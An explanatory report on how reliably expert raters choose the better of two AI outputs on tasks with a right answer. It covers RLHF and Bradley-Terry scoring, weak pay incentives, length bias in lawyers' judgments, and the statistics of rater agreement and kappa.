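# Expert pairwise feedback under weak incentives: can it identify the better of two outputs when there is a right answer?

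## What does it mean to ask an expert which of two outputs is better?

In pairwise comparison, a person called the rater reads two AI outputs for the same task and picks the better one. AI developers collect many of these choices to train and rank models. For specialist work, they hire expert raters, people with professional or advanced training in the subject, such as lawyers, physicists and accountants.

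Suppose a physicist is comparing two model-written solutions to this problem: a thin hollow ball starts from rest and rolls without slipping down a ramp one metre high. How fast is it moving at the bottom? Both solutions set the potential energy the ball loses equal to its energy of motion plus its energy of rotation, and both lay out the algebra neatly. Solution A uses the moment of inertia of a hollow ball (two-thirds of the mass times the radius squared) and gets 3.4 metres per second. Solution B is correct except that it uses two-fifths, the fraction for a solid ball, and so gets 3.7. A physicist who works through the problem will catch the error in about five minutes, but one who skims for a minute may miss it, especially if B explains its steps more fully. A physicist paid $100 an hour earns the same for the hour either way.

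The expert compares two outputs on a task with a right answer. A fact, proof, test or agreed standard settles which output is better, even if the expert cannot see it. Accuracy is the share of individual judgments that match the right answer.

One reason to ask people to compare answers is that comparing is easier than writing. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on training models from human feedback that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. This is most true when quality is easy to see. But to tell that solution B is wrong, the physicist has to do much of the work of solving the problem.

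### Training and ranking

The best-known use of these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes it in four steps. Raters rank outputs, and the developer pools the rankings wherever several people judged the same output. The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which output raters would prefer and gives any output a score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) instead updates the language model on the same pairs without a separate reward model.

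Some interfaces let raters declare a tie, while others, such as the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work, make them lean one way. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the answer to one chosen and one rejected output for training. The label therefore doesn't show whether a physicist found a wrong moment of inertia in the rejected output or guessed.

Developers also use comparisons to rank whole models. On the public leaderboard Arena, people compare answers from two models, and the site turns their votes into a ranking. Companies also pay experts to make such comparisons. For one pilot, Mercor's *Business Domain Expert* listing offers $60 to $80 an hour to 25 people in administration, marketing, human resources and accounting. Each expert works out their own answer to one realistic task before ranking five model attempts at it, a ranking that contains ten pairwise comparisons.

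Both uses need a way to turn separate choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs, and exp(r) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power r. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that a rater prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the gap between the scores matters. Fitting the model means estimating that gap from raters' choices. If raters choose A in 75 of 100 comparisons, the odds are three to one, and the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. The scores belong to individual outputs in a reward model but to whole systems on a leaderboard.

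The formula does not include correctness. If 75 of 100 raters choose the flawed solution to the ball problem, its score is 1.10 higher than the other solution's.

### Taste and right answers

Lambert tells students that "preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer," and gives the example of choosing the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. In mathematics, by contrast, a developer can build pairs automatically by ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one. The same method works for an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase", which a few lines of code can check. In these narrow domains, such pairs can be better training data than pairs that someone has judged for quality.

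A developer has little reason to pay an expert for an opinion when a computer can check the answer. Expert comparison matters most for tasks that have a right answer but no easy way to check it, such as interpreting a statute in a legal memo, diagnosing a patient, or writing a prose argument with no gaps in its reasoning.

Many real comparisons also mix the two kinds of question. One solution may be correct but curt and the other wrong but well explained, so the rater has to know which quality counts. In 2022, OpenAI instructed raters for its InstructGPT models to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne criticises these instructions for not making clear whether raters should apply the company's idea of those words, the community's or their own. Coyne suspects that vague instructions partly explain why raters so often disagree, and recommends splitting the judgment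 into separate dimensions. For the ball problem, raters would be asked which speed is right and, separately, which solution is easier to follow.

### Whose preference does a label record?

In the standard training model, as Liu and colleagues describe it, each pair of outputs has a preference probability, which can be read as the share of the whole population that prefers the first output. A rater's label is one random draw from that population. If 60 per cent of people prefer the first goldfish poem, a rater who picks the second belongs to the other 40 per cent and has made no mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore hold that preference data typically has no "true label", and that a company cannot be certain that any particular label is wrong.

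This is reasonable for poems. Now suppose that 60 of 100 physicists skim the ball problem and choose solution B. Those 60 are wrong, so the 60 per cent is an error rate. It would fall if the physicists had more time or a reason to use it, but the correct answer would not change. On the population reading, however, 60 per cent is the truth that the reward model should learn, and the 40 who caught the slip hold a minority taste. A reward model that learned the 60 per cent perfectly would score the wrong solution about 0.41 higher than the right one.

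Coyne distinguishes three roles that a rater can play. A rater may extend the designers' own judgment to cases they have no time for, may supply evidence, or may hold a kind of authority as a representative of the public. Evidence can concern a fact or what a community believes or prefers. To learn a community's preferences, a developer should recruit a representative group and preserve the disagreement in its answers. To learn a fact, the developer should recruit for expertise, can treat agreement between raters as a sign that they are converging on something real, and can often defend taking the majority view. An expert comparing two physics solutions is giving evidence about a fact, although the training formula treats the answer as a preference.

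Past practice has varied. For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened raters partly by their agreement with its own researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent. In its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic did not filter raters by agreement and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Screening by agreement with researchers tests accuracy only to the extent that the researchers' own labels are right, which is a safer assumption for everyday requests than for specialist ones.

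A different objection to the standard model is that a label may record no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on survey research in which people gave answers without holding any opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever was in front of them. They accept that varying choices can reveal a real but weak preference, as when someone picks A in 75 per cent of contexts. But the probability alone cannot distinguish such a preference from an answer that has no view behind it or that follows the wording or the order of presentation. They are mainly concerned with questions of value, and they think the standard model is plausible for many tasks with "clear quality differences between responses".

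The ball problem has a right answer, but it falls outside that easy case because the difference that makes one solution correct and the other wrong is very easy to miss. A physicist who skims both solutions and sees nothing wrong with either still has to choose, and may then go by length, layout or which solution came first.

### Three standards of reliability

People who call expert comparisons reliable may mean that single judgments are right, that pooled judgments on an item are right, or that the resulting ranking of systems is right. A developer who passes individual labels straight to DPO needs single judgments to be right. Someone compiling an answer key from five experts' votes needs the majority to be right on each item. A leaderboard publisher can tolerate many wrong labels as long as the better system ranks higher.

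Pooling judgments can make the result more or less accurate. If physicists judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the correct solution, the majority in a group of five is right about 68 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. If each instead has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the flawed solution, the majority is wrong about 68 per cent of the time in the group of five and 98 per cent in the group of 101.

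A ranking of two systems can be right even when many of the individual labels are wrong. Suppose exactly one of the two is correct on each of 1,000 problems, system X on 600 and system Y on 400. Raters who are 70 per cent accurate on both sets of problems would give X 540 votes and Y 460. X still ranks first, although the Bradley-Terry gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.16.

Now suppose that X's mistakes are obvious and Y's are well hidden. Raters choose correctly on 90 per cent of the problems that Y got right, but on only 60 per cent of those that X got right. Overall accuracy rises slightly, to 72 per cent, but X now receives 400 votes and Y 600, so the worse system wins. One can therefore infer little about a ranking from raters' overall accuracy without also knowing how their errors are divided between the two systems.

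### Weak incentives

Whether the physicist spends one minute or five on a comparison depends partly on what the extra four minutes earn. An incentive is weak when the expected extra pay for judging carefully doesn't make up for the extra time and effort. Suppose a developer checks one comparison in twenty and pays $10 for each correct choice among those it checks, and suppose care raises the physicist's chance of being right from 60 to 90 per cent. Care then earns an expected 0.05 × 0.30 × $10, or 15 cents, per comparison. If the physicist is paid per comparison and could make $100 an hour elsewhere, the extra four minutes cost $6.67. Hourly pay covers the time, leaving only the strain of concentrating, which is a smaller deterrent but seldom negligible. Liu and colleagues model the same tension formally, with a rater whose careful work takes effort that the company cannot observe.

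How much experts are paid is separate from whether their pay depends on accuracy. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared lawyers' preferences with their scores on a rubric. The data company Snorkel AI recruited some of the lawyers and typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour, depending on seniority and practice area. Others took part through their firms' pro bono practices and received nothing extra. Under these terms, neither group earned more for a better choice. The annotators for *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for retrieving text and images, labelled questions rather than comparing outputs. They had a base rate of $7 an hour with a quality adjustment of about 10 per cent, so their pay was far lower but depended slightly more on quality. The adjustment was about 70 cents an hour, or 12 cents for a question that took ten minutes.

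The published terms of Mercor, which recruits experts for AI projects, show how the usual arrangement works. Mercor's most common contracts are hourly and pay "irrespective of the quality of work", though it warns that poor work may affect future offers. Under its *Time Tracking & Pay Policies*, hours that produced low-quality output remain payable. A reviewer gives feedback, the expert corrects the work, and if it still falls short the company may end the assignment. The company withholds pay only for policy violations, for spam or bad faith, and for time not spent on the project. Tracking software may take a few screenshots an hour, which can confirm that a physicist was working but can hardly show whether they chose the right solution. Mercor's *Project Offboarding* guidance allows a project lead to give a struggling expert a trial sprint before any dismissal.

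Mercor also has fixed-sum contracts, typically for work on grading rubrics, that pay once it has approved every deliverable. Its earnings page lists bonuses separately from wages. Handshake's *Introduction to the MOVE Program* promises experts that they will see a project's hourly rate and any bonus before they join. Handshake AI's *Fellowship Expectations* warns of assessments and removal from projects. Outlier, a similar platform, pays by the hour or by the task, and some of its projects add rewards for specific outcomes.

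Hourly pay with a threat of dismissal is not necessarily a weak incentive. Suppose an expert expects another $10,000 of work, and skimming through 500 comparisons would raise the chance of losing it by ten percentage points. Being careful is then worth $1,000 to the expert, or $2 a comparison, which may well be enough. But this depends on whether a reviewer would notice the skimming. Mercor's list of common quality problems covers incomplete or off-scope work, overlooked instructions, and broken links or files that will not run. A physicist who picks the wrong solution shows none of these signs, and only someone who reworks the problem will find the mistake. Spot checks by a senior person are the normal remedy, but Liu and colleagues point out that a company which could afford enough of that person's time could hire the same person to do the labelling, and would then have to find a way to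 assess the checker.

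## How often do experts pick the better output?

To measure expert accuracy, researchers need pairs where something other than the expert's judgment determines which output is better. They can tell a model to write a strong answer and a weaker one, plant an error in correct work, or use questions that an experiment or software tests have already answered. The first method gives realistic material but leaves the most doubt about which output is better.

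### Lawyers comparing legal work

Yang and colleagues published *JudgmentBench* in May 2026. It contains 1,530 pairwise comparisons by 51 lawyers, 11 from two large US firms and 40 recruited through Snorkel AI. Their experience ranged from 3 to 35 years, with a median of 10.

The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection of realistic assignments that the legal AI company Harvey compiled in 2024. One task is to summarise how a federal anti-kickback law defines "remuneration" and how the definition might apply to a client's patient assistance programme. Another is to rewrite an indemnification clause so that it favours the client more.

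Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every output. For each output, the researchers told it to aim for a single level, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", on six qualities: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. A lawyer then saw one output from each level for the same task and compared the three possible pairs. On alternate tasks, the lawyer instead scored the three outputs against a rubric, a list of points that legal experts had written for that task.

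The higher-level output won 66.9 per cent of the comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval 62.2 to 71.5). When lawyers used the rubric, the higher-level output got the higher score only 54.2 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, which is little better than chance. On individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons between levels were ties. Scoring an output with the rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes, while a comparison took 1.9.

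The 66.9 per cent depends partly on how far apart the researchers set the levels. Before recruiting lawyers, they had GPT-5.4 compare outputs from neighbouring levels. It picked the higher one 69 per cent of the time for the upper pair and 67 per cent for the lower pair. Some other ways of varying quality, such as using models of different sizes, produced agreement of up to 90 per cent, but the researchers chose subtler differences so that the comparisons would not be trivial. Lawyers would probably have scored higher on the wider gaps.

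The instructions allowed lawyers up to 20 minutes per evaluation, but the typical comparison took about a tenth of that. Some tasks came with documents of more than 100 pages, which lawyers could skim. The interface had no option for a tie, and the instructions asked lawyers to go with a slight preference "even if it feels like a coin toss". The paper mentions no bonus for choosing the higher level.

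Lawyers chose the higher level 70.8 per cent of the time in the slower half of evaluations, against 64.9 per cent in the faster half. Taking more care may have helped, but the lawyers set their own pace, and the slower ones may have differed in other ways. Surprisingly, the least experienced lawyers did best. Those with up to seven years in practice chose the higher level about 74 per cent of the time, against only 55.7 per cent for those with 20 years or more. The senior group had just seven members, so this may be chance. Senior lawyers may also prefer a tighter memo, in which case the measure counts a reasonable professional view as a mistake.

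### How much of the lawyers' success was length?

An "excellent" output was typically twice as long as the "intermediate" one for the same task. The higher-level output was the longer of the two in 99.3 per cent of comparisons, so someone who always picked the longer output would have been right that often. The lawyers did not follow that rule, but length could still account for part of their success.

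To find out, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The "excellent" output in each pair stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new version of the lower-level output under the same quality instructions. The new version was longer than the excellent output by about as much as the old one had been shorter. For example, if the excellent output had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate output would have about 3,000. The excellent outputs had won 70.3 per cent of these pairs the first time but won 43.7 per cent the second time, so the lawyers now more often preferred the output meant to be worse.

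The researchers used a simple model to divide the original advantage into two parts, in percentage points:

before = 50 + Q + L

after = 50 + Q − L

The excellent outputs originally won 70.3 per cent of the time, which is 20.3 points above chance. In the model, this advantage is the sum of L, the part associated with length, and Q, the part associated with everything else. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of L and leaves Q the same, so L is half the difference between the original win rate and the reversed one, 43.7 per cent. That makes L 13.3 points, or about 66 per cent of the original advantage, and Q 7.0 points. Under this model, the excellent output would win only 57 per cent of the time if the two outputs were equally long.

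The estimate of length's share is rough, with a confidence interval from about 44 to 94 per cent. The model assumes that being longer helps an output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Expanding a memo from 1,000 to 3,000 words also changes more than its length, because the longer version has room for exceptions that a lawyer may be right to value. In the original comparisons, the size of the length gap made little difference. Lawyers chose the higher level 64.0 per cent of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7 per cent in the quarter with the largest. They may have responded more to which output was longer than to how much longer it was.

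Even if the outputs were equal in length, their prompted quality would not establish which was legally correct. An output prompted to be excellent can still misread a statute that one prompted to be intermediate reads correctly. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience reviewed the general method, but the researchers did not establish which output in each pair was legally sounder. The 66.9 per cent is therefore how often single judgments matched the intended order (pooled judgments matched it much more reliably). The lawyers' accuracy on points of law could be higher or lower.

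### Choosing between two possible results

In two other studies, the right answer was more certain because experts were asked which of two results was real. They faced the same kind of forced choice, though not between rival model outputs.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested neuroscientists on abstracts from papers published in 2023. Each item paired a real abstract with a copy in which another neuroscientist had changed the result but not the background or methods. For example, the copy might say that activity "increases" where the original had "decreases". The copy still had to make sense, so that nobody could spot it by looking for contradictions.

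The analysis covered 171 experts, ranging from students to professors, who made 1,011 choices on 200 items. They were right 63.4 per cent of the time. Among the fifth of choices where experts rated their expertise on the item highest, accuracy was 66.2 per cent. The paper lists participant compensation as "not applicable", so experts evidently received no reward for accuracy. Fatigue is unlikely to explain much of the error, since each expert judged only about six of these items, plus three written by GPT-4, according to a later analysis, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*.

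Fifteen language models averaged 81.4 per cent on the same 200 items, so the abstracts contained clues that the experts missed. The experts were right more often when they felt confident.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 researchers who work on language processing. They showed them descriptions of two competing ideas, such as two techniques for getting round a model's safety training, and asked which had done better in published experiments. The better idea was the one that won on more benchmarks (standard tests), and the study left out pairs that tied.

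Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, spending 9.1 minutes on average. Each was paid $50 regardless of accuracy. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent). Using just the best performer on each topic, chosen afterwards based on the same answers, raised the figure to only 60.0 per cent.

Individual experts were probably about as accurate as the majority, which was right 48.9 per cent of the time. A single judgment matched the majority 75.1 per cent of the time. If that rate was the same whether the majority was right or wrong, single judgments were right about 49 per cent of the time (0.489 × 0.751 + 0.511 × 0.249). The margin of error is roughly 15 points either way because there were only 45 pairs. Wen and colleagues also deliberately picked a hard set, on which their own specially trained model scored 64.4 per cent.

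The experts in both studies had to predict the answer because they couldn't prove it from what they were shown. The physicist with two solutions to the rolling-ball problem can find the right answer by working through it. But a physicist who only skims the solutions relies on much the same sort of impression as a neuroscientist guessing at a result. These low scores are most relevant to experts who can't or don't check the answer.

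### Code that passes or fails

Programs allow a closer test, because running them can show which one works. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe such an experiment at OpenAI. They sampled a model many times on hard programming-contest problems until they had pairs in which one program passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the passing program without running either one. The contractors came from the group OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

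Of these studies, this one comes closest to having an expert compare two model outputs when there is a right answer. It reports accuracy only in a chart by problem difficulty, without an overall percentage. Accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. The researchers concluded that with enough sampling they could produce pairs in which people struggled to tell the working program from the broken one.

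Most of the paper is about planted bugs. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle errors into code that ChatGPT had written and record what they had done. Other contractors then reviewed the altered code, taking a median of about 50 minutes per example. They could run the code and look things up, but they still caught far fewer of the bugs than CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticise code. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers' short critiques, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular software libraries, for example), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The planted bugs were harder to catch than those raters had already found in ChatGPT's ordinary output, so the reviewers would probably do better on everyday mistakes.

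Raters also miss some everyday mistakes. The same team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Where it flagged a problem, people who saw its critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6 per cent of the "flawless" answers. Because CriticGPT selected the answers only in the first exercise, the gap does not show exactly how much unaided raters miss. In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI warned that comparisons become harder as a model's mistakes become more subtle.

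Code can also be judged by standards other than passing tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, had proposed patches reviewed by four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) covers 296 patches by AI systems and 47 by people. The projects had already accepted all 47 human patches, but the maintainers did not know which patches were human-written. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly. The bonus gave them a reason to take care, but it depended on their peers' opinion rather than an answer key.

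The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, all of which had been accepted before. Most of the rejected patches were close to acceptable, as the maintainers judged the average human patch to be about 90 per cent of the way there. Some rejections may have been correct by current standards, and the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. But if the earlier acceptance counts as the right answer, they were wrong about a third of the time.

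Strictness may explain part of that gap. A strict reviewer will reject some good patches but accept few bad ones. METR also had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. A pairwise comparison removes the need to decide how strict to be, because the reviewer has to choose one of the two. Suppose a maintainer accepts 68 per cent of good patches and 4 per cent of bad ones, and chooses at random whenever the two verdicts match. If the verdicts are independent, the maintainer will choose the good patch about 82 per cent of the time. This conversion is rough, but it shows how an expert can look unreliable on single verdicts and still do fairly well on pairs.

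### Mathematical proofs

A proof is either valid or not, but usually only another mathematician can tell. Researchers therefore tend to report how much graders agree with each other rather than how often they are right.

For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues inserted errors into correct solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded 48 of the altered solutions from 0 to 7. Their grades were identical for 58 per cent of the solutions and within one point of each other for 85 per cent.

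A second part of the study comes closer to measuring the experts' accuracy. A model inserted errors intended to lower each proof's grade by a chosen number of points. In a sample of 50, the experts' grade matched the intended grade exactly in 67 per cent of cases and was within one point in about 83 per cent. Ospanov and colleagues used the experts' grades to check the model's work, but the same comparison could equally be used to check the experts. When the two grades differ, the model may have inserted a more serious error than intended, or the experts may have missed something.

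Graders agree more often when they only mark a proof "correct" or "incorrect". Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90.4 per cent for mathematics competitions. When two graders disagree, one of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy can't be higher than about 95 per cent. It could be much lower if they often make the same mistake.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) used this kind of verdict for proofs written by AI. Judges could see a reference solution where one was available, and could decline a proof that was outside their expertise or too convoluted. They marked fewer than 3 per cent of proofs as uncertain. Raters in a forced comparison usually can't decline, so they have to label the convoluted cases too. After several hundred proofs, the organisers added an AI-written summary of possible problems. The judges reported that it made them noticeably better at finding errors,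 so they had presumably missed some before.

Graders also disagree more about a proof's logic than about its final result. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, several mathematicians independently graded AI answers to 18 questions. Pairs of graders agreed on whether the final result was correct in 93.7 per cent of cases, but on whether the answer contained faulty logic in only 66.7 per cent. Some were grading outside their specialities, so the specialists who normally grade each question would probably do better.

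Missed errors seem to cause many of these disagreements. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared grades from graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants, who agreed on the quality of a solution 86.67 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, it was often because one had missed a mistake. Even so, researchers commonly treat expert grades as the correct answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used them to test an automatic grader on 840 solutions, and noted that the grader might be catching details that people had missed.

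### Difficult science questions

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that Rein and colleagues released in 2023, shows how experts do when a question has a definite answer and they have a reason to look for it. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions to be hard to answer by searching the web. Other experts then tried to answer them and could earn bonuses.

According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field were right 65 per cent of the time, or 74 per cent after correcting for mistakes identified in retrospect. Skilled non-experts were right only 34 per cent of the time, although they spent more than 30 minutes on average and could use the web freely.

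Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent on pairs. Suppose that people either know the answer or guess at random. An expert who scores 65 per cent on four options then knows about 53 per cent of the answers and would score about 77 per cent on pairs. A non-expert who scores 34 per cent knows 12 per cent and would score 56 per cent on pairs. These conversions are approximate because experts can often rule out one or two options without knowing the answer.

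Developers often test models on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. It can't measure these experts' accuracy, because it includes only questions that both expert validators answered correctly.

### Comparing the results

| Study | Who judged | Task | What fixed the right answer | Score from guessing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JudgmentBench* | 51 lawyers | Choose the better of two legal outputs | Quality level in the prompt | 50% | 66.9% |
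| *JudgmentBench*, lengths reversed | 12 of the same lawyers | Choose the better of two legal outputs | Quality level in the prompt | 50% | 43.7% (70.3% before the reversal) |
| Luo and colleagues | 171 neuroscientists | Choose the real abstract | Published result | 50% | 63.4% |
| Wen and colleagues | 25 AI researchers | Choose the idea that did better | Published benchmark results | 50% | 48.9% (majority of five) |
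| *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* | 4 software maintainers | Accept or reject a human-written patch | Earlier decision to accept it | Depends on strictness | 68% accepted |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Two experts per proof | Grade a proof from 0 to 7 | Grade the model aimed for | 12.5% | 67% exact match |
| GPQA, in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* | Experts with or studying for a PhD | Choose one of four answers | Question writer's answer | 25% | 65% |
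| GPQA, in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* | Skilled non-experts | Choose one of four answers | Question writer's answer | 25% | 34% |

The lawyers' 66.9 per cent and the neuroscientists' 63.4 per cent come from different tasks, since the lawyers were judging the quality of finished work and the neuroscientists were predicting the result of an experiment. Yang and colleagues also chose pairs with subtle differences in quality, Wen and colleagues chose difficult pairs, and GPQA's writers set out to write questions that non-experts would get wrong. A developer whose pairs contain more obvious errors should therefore expect higher accuracy than these figures.

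The judges also differed in expertise and in how long they spent. The lawyers typically spent about two minutes on a comparison, the AI researchers nine minutes, and OpenAI's code reviewers 50 minutes on a single program. The judges included software maintainers working on their own projects and contractors reviewing code that used libraries they did not know.

Pay ranged from nothing to a bonus, but no study gave similar experts the same items for different pay, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how many of the errors came from weak incentives.

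## What does it mean when experts disagree on a question that has an answer?

Developers seldom have an answer key for the comparisons they pay experts to make. They can much more easily give the same pairs to two experts and count how often both choose the same output. Even this check is often missing. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a survey of 135 papers on generated text, only 18 per cent of which analysed agreement between raters.

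If two physicists choose different solutions to the ball problem, one of them is wrong. If they agree, they may both be right, or they may both have missed the same mistake.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two experts each have accuracy p and make their mistakes independently. They are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)². A pair contains only one wrong choice, so two experts who are both wrong also agree. That gives:

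agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Two experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time therefore agree on 68 per cent of pairs (0.64 + 0.04). Solving for p turns agreement into accuracy:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two experts agree on 70 per cent of comparisons, √(2 × 0.70 − 1) is 0.632 and p, the probability that each expert is right, is about 0.82. A p of 0.18 fits equally well, because experts who are usually wrong also tend to agree with each other. Choosing 0.82 therefore requires assuming that the experts do better than chance.

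The result also depends on the experts' mistakes being independent. Suppose that on 40 per cent of pairs both experts choose the longer output, which is better half the time, and that they flip coins on the rest. They agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which again makes 70 per cent, but each expert is right only 50 per cent of the time.

If we can't assume that two experts make errors independently, their agreement rate only sets limits on their average accuracy. Suppose they agree on 70 per cent of pairs. Exactly one of them is right on each of the remaining pairs, which adds 15 points to their average accuracy. The pairs they agree on can add anything from 0 to 70 points, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 15 to 85 per cent. At 90 per cent agreement, the range is wider, from 5 to 95 per cent.

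The formula can overstate accuracy even when experts share no misleading cue. Suppose half the pairs are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other half so hard that everyone guesses. Two experts would agree on 75 per cent of pairs and each be right on 75 per cent, but the formula would put their accuracy at 85 per cent. This happens whenever both experts find the same pairs hard, so the formula's estimate of 82 per cent accuracy from 70 per cent agreement is optimistic.

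Experts can agree without being right. In Wen and colleagues' study, 75 per cent of the AI researchers' judgments matched the majority, but the majority was right only about half the time. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance. If each researcher's own vote counted towards the majority of five, people flipping coins would have matched it 69 per cent of the time.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, report agreement of 70.8 per cent between professionals. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by AI models, and spent more than an hour on the average comparison. (The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* matched the majority of other raters 66.2 per cent of the time, which is a different measure.)

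GDPval's agreement rate does not show that its experts were 82 per cent accurate. The experts could declare ties, and the researchers gave half credit when one expert declared a tie and another chose a winner. Under that rule, two people choosing at random between win, tie and loss would score 56 per cent. The experts also considered style, format and appearance, so some of their disagreements were not mistakes about a fact. Agreement also depended on the pairs being compared, and was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

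### Correcting for chance with kappa

Two experts who flip coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the developer shuffles which output comes first, experts will usually pick the first and second about equally often, and chance agreement is 50 per cent. Agreement of 70 per cent then gives a kappa of 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.40. If the experts are also equally accurate and err independently, kappa equals (2p − 1)², which makes fairly accurate experts look poor:

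| Accuracy of each expert | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.81 |

Kappa does not correct for agreement caused by shared cues. It is 0.40 both for the experts with 82 per cent accuracy and for the pair who sometimes choose the longer output and otherwise choose at random.

Kappa also falls when one label dominates. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of a label that applies to 95 per cent of items. Two raters who assign labels at random in that proportion agree 0.95² + 0.05² of the time, or 90.5 per cent. If real raters agree on 90 per cent of items, their kappa is slightly below zero. Even 95 per cent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.47. Such raters may make few mistakes, but there are too few items with the rare label to show that they can recognise them.

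German physicians disagreed on questions that had an answer in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026). Five AI models filled in the one missing medical term in sentences from students' flashcards. Ten physicians then marked the answers to 200 of these questions as correct or incorrect, judging each answer singly rather than comparing pairs. On average, two physicians agreed on 84.1 per cent of answers, and the mean kappa was 0.61.

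The physicians agreed on 89.1 per cent of answers from the smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, and 82.9 per cent of those from the larger one, Gemma 3 27B. Kappa, however, was lower for the smaller model, at 0.618 compared with 0.656. The physicians accepted only about 14 per cent of the smaller model's answers, so two people who marked almost every answer wrong would have agreed most of the time.

If the physicians made errors independently, agreement of 84.1 per cent would mean each was right about 91 per cent of the time. But all ten could see the flashcard's answer as they marked, so a mistake on the card could have misled them all. They could also abstain when they lacked the expertise, and Philipp and colleagues left those cases out of the calculation. The typical physician abstained on 2.7 per cent of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7 per cent of answers to the hardest.

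The same physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard, but they agreed far less about difficulty than about correctness. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that can handle many raters, was 0.598 for correctness and 0.208 for difficulty. This may be because the instructions asked for a personal impression of difficulty, and a question that is hard for a surgeon may be easy for a neurologist. General carelessness is a less likely explanation, because it would have lowered both figures.

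### Why experts disagree, and how to find out

Two physicists might disagree about the ball problem for several reasons, and each needs a different check. If the answer key is wrong, the experts usually disagree with the key rather than with each other.

| Cause | Example from the ball problem | Check | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One physicist skims and misses the wrong fraction | Ask the same person again | The answer often changes |
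| Missing knowledge | One physicist doesn't know the fraction for a hollow ball | Have a specialist adjudicate | The specialist can point to the error |
| Different criteria | One goes by the final speed, the other by clarity | Ask for written reasons | The reasons concern different qualities |
| Ambiguous question | The problem doesn't say whether the ball is hollow | Ask for written reasons, then review the question | Each answer is right on one reading |
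| Wrong answer key | The key gives 3.7 metres per second | Audit the key | An independent solution contradicts it |

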